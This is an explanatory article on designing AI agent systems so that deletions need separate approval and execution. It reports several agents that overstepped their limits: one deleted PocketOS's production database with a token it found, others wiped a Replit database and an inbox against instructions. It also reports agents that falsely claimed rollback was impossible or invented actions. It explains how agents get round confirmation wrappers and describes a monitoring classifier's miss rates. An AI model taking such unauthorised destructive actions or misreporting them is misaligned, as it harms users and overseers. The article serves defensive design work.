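# Separating deletion requests from deletion execution in AI agent systems

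## What happens when an agent can delete directly

An AI agent is a program that gives a task to a language model and lets the model act on files, databases and online services until the task is done. Some tasks involve deleting things, and in the simplest setup the deletion happens as soon as the model's output calls for it. Separating deletion requests from deletion execution means that the agent can only request a deletion. Software rules, and a person where necessary, must approve the request before a separate component, which holds the credential to delete, carries it out. This adds a lot of complexity to one operation, and the case for it starts with what can happen without it.

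A language model on its own only produces text and cannot open a file or contact a server. To turn it into an agent, developers wrap it in ordinary software and give it a list of functions, such as one that reads a file or one that runs a terminal command. When the model outputs a tool call (a structured message that names a function and supplies its arguments), the software runs the function and adds the result to the text the model receives next. The model then produces another tool call or a final answer. In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, a study of failures in coding agents, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) trace most of the danger to this move from suggesting to executing. A bad tool call may already have changed something by the time anyone reads it, whereas a bad suggestion has no effect until a developer accepts it.

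Most things an agent might delete are managed by a service that checks who is making a request. The agent therefore needs a credential, a secret such as an API token that proves the caller may act. (An API is the interface through which programs operate a service.) Railway, for example, is a company that hosts applications and databases. Its *Public API* explains that the caller puts the token in the header of a web request. The body of the request names the operation and its target. If the token is valid and covers the operation, the server carries it out.

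In direct invocation, a tool call runs immediately with the credentials available to the agent. These can include credentials that nobody gave it. For example, an agent that can read the files on a developer's laptop can use any token stored in them.

When an agent can delete directly, its request contains a token, an operation and an identifier, but no field for the reason. An engineer retiring an old database, a script cleaning up after a test and an agent that has misread an error message can all send identical requests, so the service can't tell them apart. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway engineer Mahmoud Abdelwahab explains how one of the company's customers had just lost a production database. He describes Railway's rule as "you authenticate, you call a mutation, the mutation runs," where a mutation is an operation that changes data.

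### The PocketOS deletion

The customer was PocketOS, a small company that makes software car-rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which the company's founder, Jer Crane, posted on X on 25 April 2026, the day after the deletion.

On the Friday afternoon, an agent in the code editor Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment. Developers test changes in staging, which is a copy of production, the live system that customers use. The agent ran into a credential mismatch, meaning roughly that a login detail wasn't what the system expected. Although nobody had asked it to delete anything, it tried to clear the error by deleting a Railway volume, which is a virtual disk.

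The agent needed a token to do that, so it searched and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove custom web domains with Railway's command-line tool. The agent then ran one command, which sent Railway a volumeDelete call with the token in the header and the volume's identifier in the body. Railway's server accepted the token and deleted the volume, which held the production database. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds.

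The backups disappeared too, because Railway tied a volume's backups to the volume itself. The newest copy Crane could still reach was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect rental cars, and the rental firms had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. He writes that he alerted Railway within ten minutes of the deletion, and that more than 30 hours later the company still could not tell him whether it could recover the data.

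On the Sunday, Crane announced that Railway had restored everything. Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that both Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, say the restoration took about 30 minutes once they were in contact. (Leib dates the deletion to the Saturday, but Crane's own post dates it to the Friday.) If the 30-minute figure is right, PocketOS spent most of the outage waiting for someone who knew the data still existed.

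### Where the two accounts part

Crane and Railway agree on the mechanics, including the text of the command, but disagree about whether the token's access could have been limited. Crane writes that Railway offered no way to limit a token by operation, environment or resource, so "every token is effectively root", meaning it has the unrestricted access of a computer's administrator account. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed and that this one had account scope, the widest available. He concedes that the page for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious and that the easiest path gave more access than the job needed.

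The documents support Railway on whether tokens can be limited to one environment. Railway's *Public API Reference*, in a version from before the incident, describes a project token that works in only one environment of one project. Crane is much closer to the truth on whether tokens can be limited to certain operations. An account token can do anything its owner can do. A project token works in fewer places, but it can still delete. In *Project Token Can’t Rename Volumes*, a user of Railway's forum, 0xsikipon, complained that project tokens could create, update and delete volumes but not rename them. Another user, mariocodesforfun, had asked well before the incident whether Railway offered read-only access, and learned that tokens inherit the user's access. The exception is OAuth, which lets a user approve specific permissions for an outside application, but Railway had designed it for apps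 that log people in rather than for a token in a developer's file.

A project token for staging would probably have saved the database, since the volume belonged to production. But Crane wanted the token for managing domains, and if those were the live domains, the correct project token would have been one for production, which could also have deleted the production volume. A narrower scope limits where an agent can do damage, but on Railway's ordinary tokens it did not remove the power to delete from a credential made for another purpose.

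The disagreement about backups is easier to settle. Crane wrote that they were gone, but Railway still held a copy of the data that he couldn't reach. He had good reason to believe the backups were gone, because the caveats in Railway's *Backups* include the line "Wiping a volume deletes all backups." Abdelwahab says that the deletion cascaded to the backups and made them look unavailable in the interface, and that Railway separately keeps off-site copies in case of disaster. Neither he nor Cooper specifies which copy the restored data came from.

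Cooper and Crane disagree about who was at fault. Cooper told ABC News that a "rogue customer AI" with a fully permissioned token had called an old endpoint that lacked the delay Railway applied to deletions elsewhere (48 hours in its dashboard). Crane blames Railway's design and Cursor's marketing, though he later accepted some of the blame. PC Gamer's *Here we go again* (2026) reproduces a reply in which he wrote, "Our mistake was having a production key on our computer." Everyone agrees that a valid token and one call were enough to delete the data, and this matters more for the design of agent systems than who was at fault.

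### The agent's "confession"

After the deletion, Crane asked the agent why. In its reply, the agent quoted a rule against guessing, admitted it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging, and listed the instructions it had violated. Crane presents this as the agent "on the record, in writing", and much of the press coverage led with the reply.

An agent's explanation after a deletion is weak evidence of why it acted. The model has no separate log of its motives, so when asked "why did you do that?", it generates a plausible continuation of a conversation that now contains a deleted database, an angry owner and a set of rules. An apologetic list of broken rules fits that conversation well, whatever process produced the original call.

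An earlier case shows that such statements can be badly wrong. In July 2025, Fortune (2025) reported, an agent on the coding platform Replit wiped a database with records on more than 1,200 executives during a declared freeze on changes. The agent then confessed to the database's owner, Jason Lemkin, and claimed to have panicked. It also told him that a rollback was impossible, but he tried one anyway and it worked, according to the software blogger Vanlightly. Nobody can check an agent's report of its inner state, so it deserves even less trust than a claim like the one about the rollback, which a user can check in a few minutes.

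Other evidence supports parts of the PocketOS text. Crane confirms that the agent's instructions included rules against destructive commands, and the command itself appears in both accounts. The claim about having guessed may be true, or nothing resembling a guess may have taken place.

### Why deletion differs from other writes

A write is any operation that changes stored data, and agents get many writes wrong. In one case that Al Hasan and Biswas describe, an agent set up an oversized cloud database at $375 a month to hold 35 megabytes of data. The developer noticed six months later, when the bill had reached $2,400. The database still existed, so the developer could inspect it, work out what had happened and switch it off. A deletion can be harder to correct because it may remove what a person needs to fix the mistake, and if no other copy exists, the data can't be recovered.

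The length of a delete call is also unrelated to how much it will destroy. The identifier for an empty test disk is as long as the identifier for a disk that holds a whole business's data. The effects can also spread beyond the named object, as they did to PocketOS's backups. A short database command that updates every row in a table destroys the old values as surely as a deletion would, so a system that guards only operations with "delete" in their name will miss some of the most destructive ones.

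Recovery also depends on how soon someone notices the deletion. Crane knew about the PocketOS deletion within minutes, but data that nobody reads until the end of the quarter can disappear without producing an error message while the backups age. Under its documented schedule, Railway keeps daily backups for 6 days, weekly ones for 27 and monthly ones for 89. If an agent deletes records inside a volume but leaves the volume in place, a team that notices within a week or two can restore them from a backup, but after four months every scheduled backup from before the deletion has expired. The schedule does not help if the volume itself is deleted. Railway warns in its guide for Postgres databases that volume backups protect against "data mistakes, not against deleting the volume itself".

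### How often it happens

Nobody has a good figure for how often agents delete things they should not. The best available measure comes from Al Hasan and Biswas, who collected 16,586 GitHub issues (bug reports and complaints filed by users) from the repositories of 13 widely used models and coding tools. Three open language models voted on which issues described a safety failure, which left 789. Three human annotators then read those, removed setup errors, disguised feature requests and bugs without real consequences, and kept 547.

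Of the 547 incidents, 134 (24.5%) involved what the study calls destructive operations, meaning irreversible commands that permanently deleted data, code or system files without authorisation. Only violations of the user's instructions were more common, at 221. The annotators recorded data loss in 170 incidents (31.1%). Deletion happened mostly during tasks with another purpose, with 77 of the destructive cases arising during bug fixing and 65 during setup or configuration, including some counted in both groups. Fixing a credential mismatch in staging could count as either. The study also found 86 incidents in which an agent claimed, without evidence, to have done or investigated something, which is another reason to treat agents' confessions with caution.

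The 24.5% is a share of reported failures, not the chance that an agent will delete something on a given task. Al Hasan and Biswas warn against reading it as that chance because they had no count of the sessions in which nothing went wrong. People are more likely to report a lost database than a clumsy edit, so the sample over-represents severe cases. It also over-represents a few busy public repositories, especially Claude Code's, and probably misses many failures that companies handle internally. The monthly counts stop in January 2026, and the reports do not consistently record which model version was running.

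The individual reports are useful even without a rate. In one, a developer asked an agent to debug an authorisation error. The agent searched the developer's machine for credentials, took secrets from a configuration file and put them in a network request. The PocketOS agent followed almost the same steps, but its request was a deletion.

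## How a deletion request differs from a delete call

A delete call takes effect as soon as the service accepts the credential, whereas a deletion request only submits a proposed deletion for other software to evaluate. Filing a request adds a line to a list and changes nothing else, so a mistaken request does little damage. This holds only if the agent can't approve its own request or cause the same deletion some other way.

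Suppose an agent tidying a staging environment finds twelve storage volumes that appear to have been unused for 30 days. If the agent can delete them directly, it sends twelve delete calls and the volumes are gone within seconds. With a request tool, it instead files one record covering all twelve volumes, which stay in place while people and other programs review the request.

### The pending action

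That record is a pending action, meaning a stored record of an operation that has been requested but not carried out. The request store is the software that keeps these records. A pending action for a deletion needs six fields, shown below for the twelve volumes.

| Field | Content | Who fills it in |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Requester | The staging cleanup agent, working for the engineer who started it | The request store, from the agent's credential |
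| Exact targets | vol-01, vol-02, vol-03, vol-04, vol-05, vol-06, vol-07, vol-08, vol-09, vol-10, vol-11, vol-12 | The agent |
| Reason | Remove unused storage from staging | The agent |
| Evidence | Storage metrics with no reads or writes on any of the twelve for 30 days | The agent, with a link to the metrics |
| Expiry | 24 hours after filing | The request store |
| Status | Requested | The request store at filing; later the policy engine, approver, executor or clock |

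The store identifies the requester by the credential sent with the request. If it relied on the agent's own text, an agent could file a request under someone else's name.

The request has separate fields for the reason and the evidence because the reason, though helpful to a reviewer, was written by a language model and can't be checked directly. An approver can check "No reads or writes for 30 days" against the storage metrics. "Unused" is the agent's conclusion from those metrics, but a volume that some job reads once a quarter could have produced the same ones.

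A deletion request lists its targets by individual identifier because a description such as "all unused volumes in staging" could match a different set tomorrow. The request also has an expiry because, without one, an approver clearing a backlog three weeks later could trigger a deletion based on outdated evidence.

The status field is the main thing that separates a deletion request from its execution. It can hold seven values, and only certain parties can change a record's status from one value to another.

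| From | To | Who causes the change | When |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No record | Requested | Agent | It files the request |
| Requested | Denied | Policy engine | A rule forbids the deletion |
| Requested | Awaiting approval | Policy engine | A rule calls for a human decision |
| Requested | Approved | Policy engine | A rule allows the deletion without a human |
| Awaiting approval | Approved or denied | Approver | The approver decides |
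| Requested, awaiting approval or approved | Expired | The store's clock | The expiry time passes before execution starts |
| Approved | Executed | Executor | It has deleted every target |
| Approved | Failed | Executor | It refuses to start or cannot finish |

The policy engine is software that checks a request against rules and returns a decision to allow it, deny it or ask a human. The approver is the person entitled to accept or refuse the request. The executor is the separate component that holds the credential to delete.

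The agent appears in only one row of the table. It can create a record and later read its status, but it can't change the status. No row goes directly from requested to executed. Denied, executed, failed and expired are all final. To ask again for the volumes to be deleted after a denial, the agent has to file a new request, and a reviewer can then see both requests.

A request marked "failed" may still have deleted some of its targets. If the storage service stops responding after the executor has deleted seven of twelve volumes, the record ends as failed, so the executor should note the result for each target. Deleting the remaining five would need a new request. If nobody answers the request, the record expires and the data stays.

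### Three designs that look similar

Many agent systems ask before they delete something. They differ in where they keep the credential to delete, which determines what happens if the agent doesn't ask. In the table, "the agent's process" means the running program that contains the model's tools and any credentials they use.

| Design | Who holds the credential to delete | If the agent ignores the rule |
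| --- | --- | --- |
| Instruction to ask first | The agent's process | The deletion goes ahead |
| Confirmation prompt around a delete function | The agent's process | The agent can send the call through another tool, and the deletion goes ahead |
| Framework pause before the call | The agent's process | A call through a tool that doesn't trigger the pause goes ahead |
| Deletion request with a separate executor | The executor | The agent has nothing to delete with, and the data stays |

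An instruction to ask before deleting is only text in the model's input. In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, lost emails to OpenClaw, an open-source agent, despite giving it such an instruction. She had asked it to look through an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and told it "don't action until I tell you to". The workflow had run well for weeks on a test inbox, according to Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*.

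The agent began deleting emails from the real inbox. The Indian Express' *When AI agents misfire* describes a screenshot in which it announced a plan to trash everything older than 15 February that wasn't on its keep list. Yue told it to stop, but it kept deleting. She couldn't halt it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini and killed the processes there. Goldman writes that the agent deleted the entire inbox, but The Indian Express and Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* both report hundreds of deleted emails, which fits better with a plan that spared recent mail.

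Yue blames compaction. When a long session approaches the limit on how much text a model can take in at once, the agent's software replaces earlier text with a shorter summary. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger this, and she says the agent lost her instruction when it did. The explanation is plausible, but nobody has confirmed it independently. Yue had also removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files, and said she hadn't worked out whether she had missed one.

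Afterwards the agent added a rule to its permanent memory to present a plan and get explicit consent before any bulk action. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, text stored there survives compaction, so the new rule should last longer than the old one. But the agent kept the same access to the mailbox, and the rule still works only if the model follows it. If the agent had been able to read mail and request deletions but not carry them out, the lost instruction would have left Yue with a long queue of pending requests and an intact inbox.

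*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines how often agents exceed what their user authorised when only the instruction restricts them. The researchers, from Northeastern University, Carnegie Mellon University and UNC-Chapel Hill, expanded 44 documented cases of this into 286 tasks. They ran each task on four models, at two levels of reasoning effort and in three agent frameworks, for 6,864 runs in all. They deliberately left the unauthorised action possible. For example, an agent that could delete files in its workspace kept that ability even when the user hadn't given it permission to do so.

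Agents took an unauthorised action in 19.2% of runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for GLM 5.3, both in the same framework. More reasoning made almost no difference (19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high). In 87 matched pairs of tasks, agents took unauthorised actions more often under ordinary pressures than under malicious text planted in their surroundings (23.5% against 17.6%). No attacker was involved in the accidental deletions in the PocketOS case or in Yue's, so filtering out malicious text would not have helped in either.

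Every task included an opportunity to overstep that some agent had already taken in practice, so the 19.2% is not a rate for everyday use. Some of the limits were only implied, so the figure also doesn't measure how often agents disobey an explicit order to ask first. In one example, a user let the agent consult a programming forum, and the agent posted a reply containing sensitive code. The figure may also be too low, because the researchers counted only the violations they had specified for each task in advance.

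Agents seem to overstep less often when they ask first. Zhang and colleagues gave the agents a simulated user who would refuse any unauthorised action they proposed. Agents overstepped in 14.0% of the runs where they consulted this user before finishing, compared with 21.6% of the other runs. The agents chose when to ask, so the two groups of runs may have differed in other ways. Even if asking explains the whole gap, a 14.0% rate is far too high if asking is the only control on permanent deletion.

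A confirmation prompt in code is more reliable than an instruction to the model. For example, a developer can wrap an agent's delete_volume function so that it prints "Delete vol-01? y/n" and waits for a person to answer. The prompt is not stored in the model's context, so it can't be lost from there or removed by compaction. If the agent has only a few fixed functions and no terminal or file access, this wrapper may be enough.

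Coding agents usually have a terminal and can edit their own tools. The wrapped function needs a token, which is normally stored in a settings file or in the memory of the same process. An agent with a terminal can read the token and send the web request itself, without the user ever seeing a prompt. An agent that can edit its own tools can also remove the wrapper. A model with no bad intent could bypass the wrapper in either way if it hits an error in delete_volume and tries the next thing that might work.

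A framework pause comes closest to a real deletion request. Some frameworks for building agents let a developer mark certain tools as needing approval. When the model calls one of them, the framework saves the run and waits, perhaps for hours, until a person answers. The pause therefore has a stored record and an approver, who can be somewhere else. But the agent's process keeps its own credential whatever the person decides. If the person approves, the framework resumes the process, which uses that credential to make the call. If the person refuses, the model may look for another way to finish its task.

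A developer can turn a framework's approval pause into the full design mostly by changing its last step. After approval, the tool hands the request to a separate executor, and the developer removes the deletion credential from everywhere the agent can reach. The approval screen might look the same to the approver.

### Drafts in OpenPort

*OpenPort Protocol* (Zhu, Wang et al., 2026) specifies a version of this design for writes in general. The agent reaches an application through a gateway, a server that the application's operator controls. The paper calls a pending action a draft, and one of its examples is a tool that permanently deletes a transaction from an accounting system.

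The gateway checks every request server-side, in a fixed order. It starts with the credential, the network address and the number of recent requests. It then checks whether the agent's permissions cover the tool, whether policy allows this use and whether the target is inside the workspace the agent serves. The first check to fail determines which error the agent receives, so with a fixed order the same faulty request should always get the same error.

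In OpenPort, a request that fails a check produces no draft. The gateway returns an error and, if it has identified the caller, writes an entry in the audit log. In the seven-state scheme above, by contrast, a denied request stays in the store as a record. OpenPort's approach keeps a runaway agent from flooding the review queue, but a reviewer who wants to know what the agent tried earlier has to check the audit log.

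A write request that passes becomes a draft unless the operator has arranged otherwise. An operator then approves or rejects it through a separate administrative interface. Zhu and colleagues require more than the agent's credential to approve a high-risk write. Their drafts have four states (draft, confirmed, canceled and failed), and a separate record holds the execution result. The drafts have no expired state, so a month-old draft can still be approved unless the operator adds a time limit.

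Operators can also open a window during which some tools run without review. This is a standing grant, an approval given once that covers later actions of a stated kind. The gateway executes a request from application *a* for tool *t* immediately only if the following condition is true, where ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not":

execute ∧ ¬forceDraft ∧ enabled(*a*, *t*) ∧ now < expiry(*a*, *t*) ∧ (list is empty ∨ *t* is on the list) ∧ (risk(*t*) is not high ∨ (justification is not empty ∧ guards pass))

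A request is executed immediately only if the agent asked for immediate execution and did not also ask for a draft. The operator must have switched on automatic execution, and the window for it must still be open. If there is a list of permitted tools, the tool must be on it. A high-risk tool also needs a written justification and must pass any extra guards the operator has set up, such as a check that the request matches an earlier preview of its effects. If any condition is not met, the request becomes a draft and waits.

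The condition is easier to meet than it looks. An empty list permits every tool, so if an operator opens a window and forgets to fill in the list, only the other settings limit the agent. The justification can be any text, and the agent writes it, which a language model will rarely fail to do. If the operator has set up no extra guards, a permanent deletion could go through during an open window with only a sentence the agent made up to justify it.

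When the gateway refuses a request or holds it as a draft, it returns a fixed reason code. If the agent asks for immediate execution and the operator hasn't enabled it, the code is `agent.auto_execute_disabled`, and the recommended response is to accept the draft and leave the decision to an operator. For `agent.policy_denied`, the recommendation is to tell the operator and not to retry blindly. The PocketOS agent ran into a credential error and improvised. An agent told that a person has to decide has less reason to look for a workaround, though the gateway can't force it to follow the recommendation.

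The test results for OpenPort so far are good evidence that a team can build the design, but they don't measure how many bad deletions it would prevent. Version 0.1.0 passes 20 unit tests and a small set of conformance checks. The conformance checks cover the path from draft to approval, but not yet the completeness of the audit log. The tests exercise the gateway, not a live agent. The reference software keeps drafts in memory, so a restart would lose them.

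### No other route

Zhu and colleagues assume that the agent can't reach the application's database directly. Every version of the design needs some form of this assumption, because an agent with another route to deletion could bypass the request tool.

At PocketOS, a request tool with a policy engine and an approver behind it would not have prevented the deletion. The agent didn't need a deletion tool because it had a terminal and a token that Railway's server accepted, and it would still have had both.

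Any of several changes would have prevented the immediate deletion. PocketOS could have kept the token off the machine, or Railway could have offered ordinary tokens without the power to delete. Railway could also have turned every volumeDelete call into a pending action on its own servers, whoever sent it. This last change would have protected customers most dependably, because it would have covered forgotten tokens too. Railway delayed deletions made through its dashboard, but not volumeDelete calls for the same volume.

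The team would also have to look for ways the agent could destroy the twelve staging volumes or their data without calling an operation named "delete". The agent might be able to remove the volumes from a configuration file, causing an automated tool to delete them because they are no longer listed. It might overwrite the disks, or change a build script that runs with a stronger credential than the agent's so that the script deletes the volumes. If the agent works in a browser where the approver is logged in, it could press the approve button itself.

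Permissions can change too. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) illustrates this with the question of whether someone called O'Hara could access a file. Answering it requires checking whether O'Hara has access now, whether O'Hara can change who has access, whether O'Hara can change who may make that change, and so on. Similarly, an agent that has no permission to delete but has permission to edit the policy engine's rules could grant itself permission to delete.

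Scripted tests in *Responsibility Boundaries for Agentic Systems* (2026) suggest a way to check the condition. In one, a coordinating agent proposes to call an invoice tool directly. The tool exists and the input is valid, but a specialist agent holds the authority to use it, so the runtime blocks the call. The tests pair the blocked operation with a permitted one. Without the permitted operation, a refusal might only mean that the tool was broken.

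A team could do the same with a disposable volume. It would try to delete the volume from inside the agent's environment, using every credential and tool it could find there, and each attempt should fail. It would then send an approved request to the executor, which should delete the volume. This tests only the routes the team thinks of. PocketOS, for example, would have had to think of a token that Crane had created for managing web domains.

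### Older security principles

Saltzer and Schroeder described the no-other-route condition half a century ago as complete mediation, the principle that a system must check every access to every object for authority. They applied it to normal operation and also to recovery and maintenance, where a team is most likely to leave an old script with full access. They were also wary of systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since. An approval waiting in a queue is also an earlier result that may be out of date by the time the system uses it.

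The split between requesting and executing comes from another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, separation of privilege. A mechanism that needs two keys is safer than one that needs a single key, provided that different people or programs hold them, because no single accident or deception is then enough to unlock it. Saltzer and Schroeder credit the point to Roger Needham in 1973 and give the bank safe-deposit box as an example. A confirmation prompt inside the agent's process does not meet this standard, because the same process holds both keys. When the policy engine approves a request without a human, the second key is a rule that somebody wrote in advance, so the protection it adds depends on the quality of that rule.

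Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary includes a term close to "deletion request", which is "prescript", a rule that someone must follow before getting access. Having to follow the rule creates an opportunity for human judgment about whether the access is needed. Under their principle of fail-safe defaults, access should depend on explicit permission. OpenPort follows this principle in most places, but an empty tool list permits everything. Saltzer and Schroeder offered their principles as warnings rather than absolute rules, and this exception warrants a closer look.

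David Clark and David Wilson brought the same idea from accounting into computer security in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987). They argued that businesses worry most about fraud and error in their records, and that separation of duty is one of their main defences. A company splits a purchase into steps, such as placing the order, recording the delivery and authorising the payment. It gives these steps to different people so that an employee who invents an order can't also authorise the payment for it.

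Offices don't always have enough staff to give each person one permanent job. A more flexible rule lets a clerk both prepare vouchers and issue cheques, but not for the same voucher. The software then has to record who did what on each voucher, which is harder than giving everyone a fixed role.

Deletion requests raise the same problem, because the agent is working for somebody. If approval is meant only to catch the agent's mistakes, the engineer who started the staging cleanup should probably be able to approve the deletion of the twelve volumes, since that engineer may know them better than anyone. If approval is also meant to catch the engineer's mistakes, such as pointing the agent at the wrong environment, someone else has to approve. The policy engine can enforce this stricter rule only if the request identifies who started the agent, so the requester field names the engineer as well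 as the agent.

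## How a policy engine decides which deletions need a human

Every deletion request reaches the policy engine with the status "requested", and the engine's answer determines whether a person looks at it before the executor acts. The engine computes a function of four inputs:

decision(requester, action, arguments, state) ∈ {allow, deny, ask}

For the twelve volumes, the requester is the cleanup agent together with the engineer who started it, the action is deleting a volume, and the arguments are the twelve identifiers. The state is whatever else the rules refer to, such as the environment each volume belongs to and the date of its last read or write. The agent supplies the action and the arguments, but the engine has to look up the state itself. If the engine relied on the agent's description, an agent that mistook a production volume for a staging one would pass that mistake on to the engine.

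*Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) defines a very similar function for a runtime, the software that runs an agent's tool calls. A rule in Agentao applies only when three conditions hold, one on the tool's name, one on the arguments and one on the state. With fixed rules like these, the same request in the same state always gets the same answer, so a team can test its policy before any agent uses it. For example, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) supplies twelve test cases with its policy for agents' actions.

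### Why denials come first

Several rules can apply to the same request. Suppose one rule lets the cleanup agent delete any volume unused for 30 days, and another forbids anyone to delete a production volume. If vol-02 is a production volume that has been unused for 30 days, both rules apply to a request to delete it. An engine that checks the rules in order and applies the first match will block the deletion only if the prohibition comes before the permission.

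Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, call the usual solution an Approval Gate. The engine checks the deny rules first, and nothing can override them. It then checks the allow rules, which let routine actions proceed without review. Anything that neither set covers goes to a human. Huang and Zhou assign actions to each set by whether someone can undo them and how much damage a mistaken one would do.

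A policy engine can also make the order of rules irrelevant. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes permission software that finds every matching rule and applies the most restrictive one. A denial then takes precedence wherever it appears in the list, which helps if several people edit the rules. But "ask" also overrides "allow", so nobody can write a narrow permission as an exception to a broad rule that requires a human.

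A policy engine's last rule decides every call that no earlier rule matched. In Agentao, the engine starts with hard-coded safety checks and other denials, then applies the host application's rules, then those of the current permission mode. If none of these match, it allows the call unless the tool has a flag requiring confirmation. A deletion tool may therefore run without review if its developer forgets the flag. The order of the rules can also let a deletion through. Because the host's rules come before the mode's, a broad host rule allowing shell commands would take effect before a mode rule against destructive ones, unless an earlier check had already caught the command.

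Darapaneni and colleagues instead deny by default. That protects the data but also blocks legitimate deletions that the policy's author didn't foresee, and somebody then has to change the policy. Asking a human by default is a reasonable compromise for deletions, as long as an unanswered request expires and leaves the data alone.

### A policy for the twelve volumes

The following policy has four rules. The engine checks each volume against them from the top and stops at the first match.

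```
1. DENY   if the environment is production
2. DENY   if the data type is customer records
3. ALLOW  if the environment is staging
          and the data type is test data
          and the agent has asked to delete at most 3 volumes in 24 hours
          and a backup kept outside the volume passed a restore test this week
          and the last read or write was at least 30 days ago
4. ASK    in every other case
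```

Environment, data type and number of targets are rough measures of how much damage a mistaken deletion would do. The backup condition addresses whether anyone could undo the deletion. It requires a restore test because an untested backup may be empty or corrupt, and a separate location because Railway's backups disappeared from PocketOS's view along with the volume. The data's age is evidence, not proof, that nobody needs it.

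The third condition counts volumes over 24 hours, including those in the current request. If it counted only the targets in each request, an agent could bypass the limit by filing twelve requests for one volume each. This could happen unintentionally, since some agents work through a list one item at a time.

In the storage service's records, vol-02 has a production label, so rule 1 denies its deletion. Its 30 idle days make no difference because the engine doesn't reach rule 3. The other eleven volumes have staging labels and hold no customer records, so neither denial rule applies. Rule 3 doesn't apply either, because the agent has asked to delete twelve volumes and the limit is three. The eleven therefore go to the approver under rule 4, regardless of their age or the quality of their backups.

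The agent filed a single record for all twelve, so the store must split it into a denied record for vol-02 and a record for the other eleven that awaits approval. A stricter engine could refuse the whole batch because a production volume in a list of staging leftovers suggests the agent compiled the list badly. Splitting saves the agent from filing again, but the approver should still see that vol-02 was on the original list.

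Rule 3 is the most debatable because it allows some deletions without human approval. Amazon Web Services' guidance *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* recommends a stricter baseline. Agents may read freely, low-risk writes need one reviewer, and data deletion needs stricter approval, as do payments and external messages. Depending on the organisation's risk policy, that can mean one reviewer, several, or confirmation through a separate channel. Darapaneni and colleagues also require review of every deletion a user requests, whatever its value, because they class deletion as irreversible. Their policy forbids all irreversible actions when the instruction came from content the agent retrieved, such as a web page.

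Rule 3 reduces the number of requests sent to reviewers, who have limited attention. AWS warns that sending every action to a human leads people to approve requests without checking them. A team with hundreds of disposable test volumes may reasonably keep the rule if it has tested its backups by restoring them. A team that is unsure about its backups can remove rule 3, and the policy will still work, but more requests will go to the approver.

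### Rules or a model as the judge

A fixed rule can check a label but not what a user meant. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples from the company's internal incident log. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent listed the branches on the remote server, picked some by pattern and issued a delete command. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else. Either command would have been fine if the user had asked for exactly that.

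A language model can read the conversation and assess whether the user asked for the action. But AWS argues that a model shouldn't make the final decision if its input includes the same untrusted content as the request, because an attacker could plant text that causes it to classify the request as low-risk. AWS wants deterministic rules, which always give the same answer to the same inputs, to make that decision. A model can still contribute an assessment, which the rules then check.

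Auto mode in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, gives the model a much larger role. A tool call can pass through three tiers. The first allows tools that can't change anything, such as file reads, and actions the user's settings permit. The second allows edits to files inside the project, which the user can review through version control. Everything else, including shell commands, goes to a classifier, a language model that decides whether to block the call.

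The classifier works in two stages. The first makes a single block-or-allow decision, with instructions to err on the side of blocking. If it blocks, the second stage reasons through the same input before deciding. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's prose so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve an action. It also removes tool outputs, since malicious instructions usually enter through them.

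When the classifier blocks a call, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach without working around the block. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the software prompts the user. If no user is available, it ends the process. The agent keeps its credentials, so auto mode checks the agent's direct calls but does not provide a separate executor.

Anthropic has published several miss rates, each measured on different material.

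| What the classifier judged | Dangerous actions it missed |
| --- | --- |
| 52 real actions in which Claude went beyond what an Anthropic employee wanted | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside | 5.7% |
| 1,053 clearly dangerous commands from a coding study | 11% |
| Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, inserted into real coding sessions | 12%, then 7% after Anthropic strengthened the classifier |

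The 17% figure is the most relevant to accidental deletion, but it comes from the smallest sample. It represents about nine misses in 52, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. None of the tests isolates deletions. The last two figures come from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) and concern different actions, so the drop from 17% to 11% doesn't show that the classifier improved. Only the two Apollo figures compare the classifier before and after a change.

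Part of the 17% miss rate came from a deliberate choice. The first stage alone missed only 6.6% of the same real actions, but it also blocked 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic employees. Adding the second stage cut those false alarms to 0.4% but let through more of the dangerous actions. That may be a good trade for a coding agent that makes hundreds of calls in a session. A policy engine that handles only deletion requests sees far fewer calls, and each miss could do much more harm, so it could stay closer to the first stage's more cautious setting.

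In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised that an action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, it might take "clean up the PR" as permission to force-push, which overwrites the history of a shared branch. Anthropic withholds tool outputs, which partly addresses AWS's objection that planted text can mislead models, but the classifier can misread consent even when there is no attacker.

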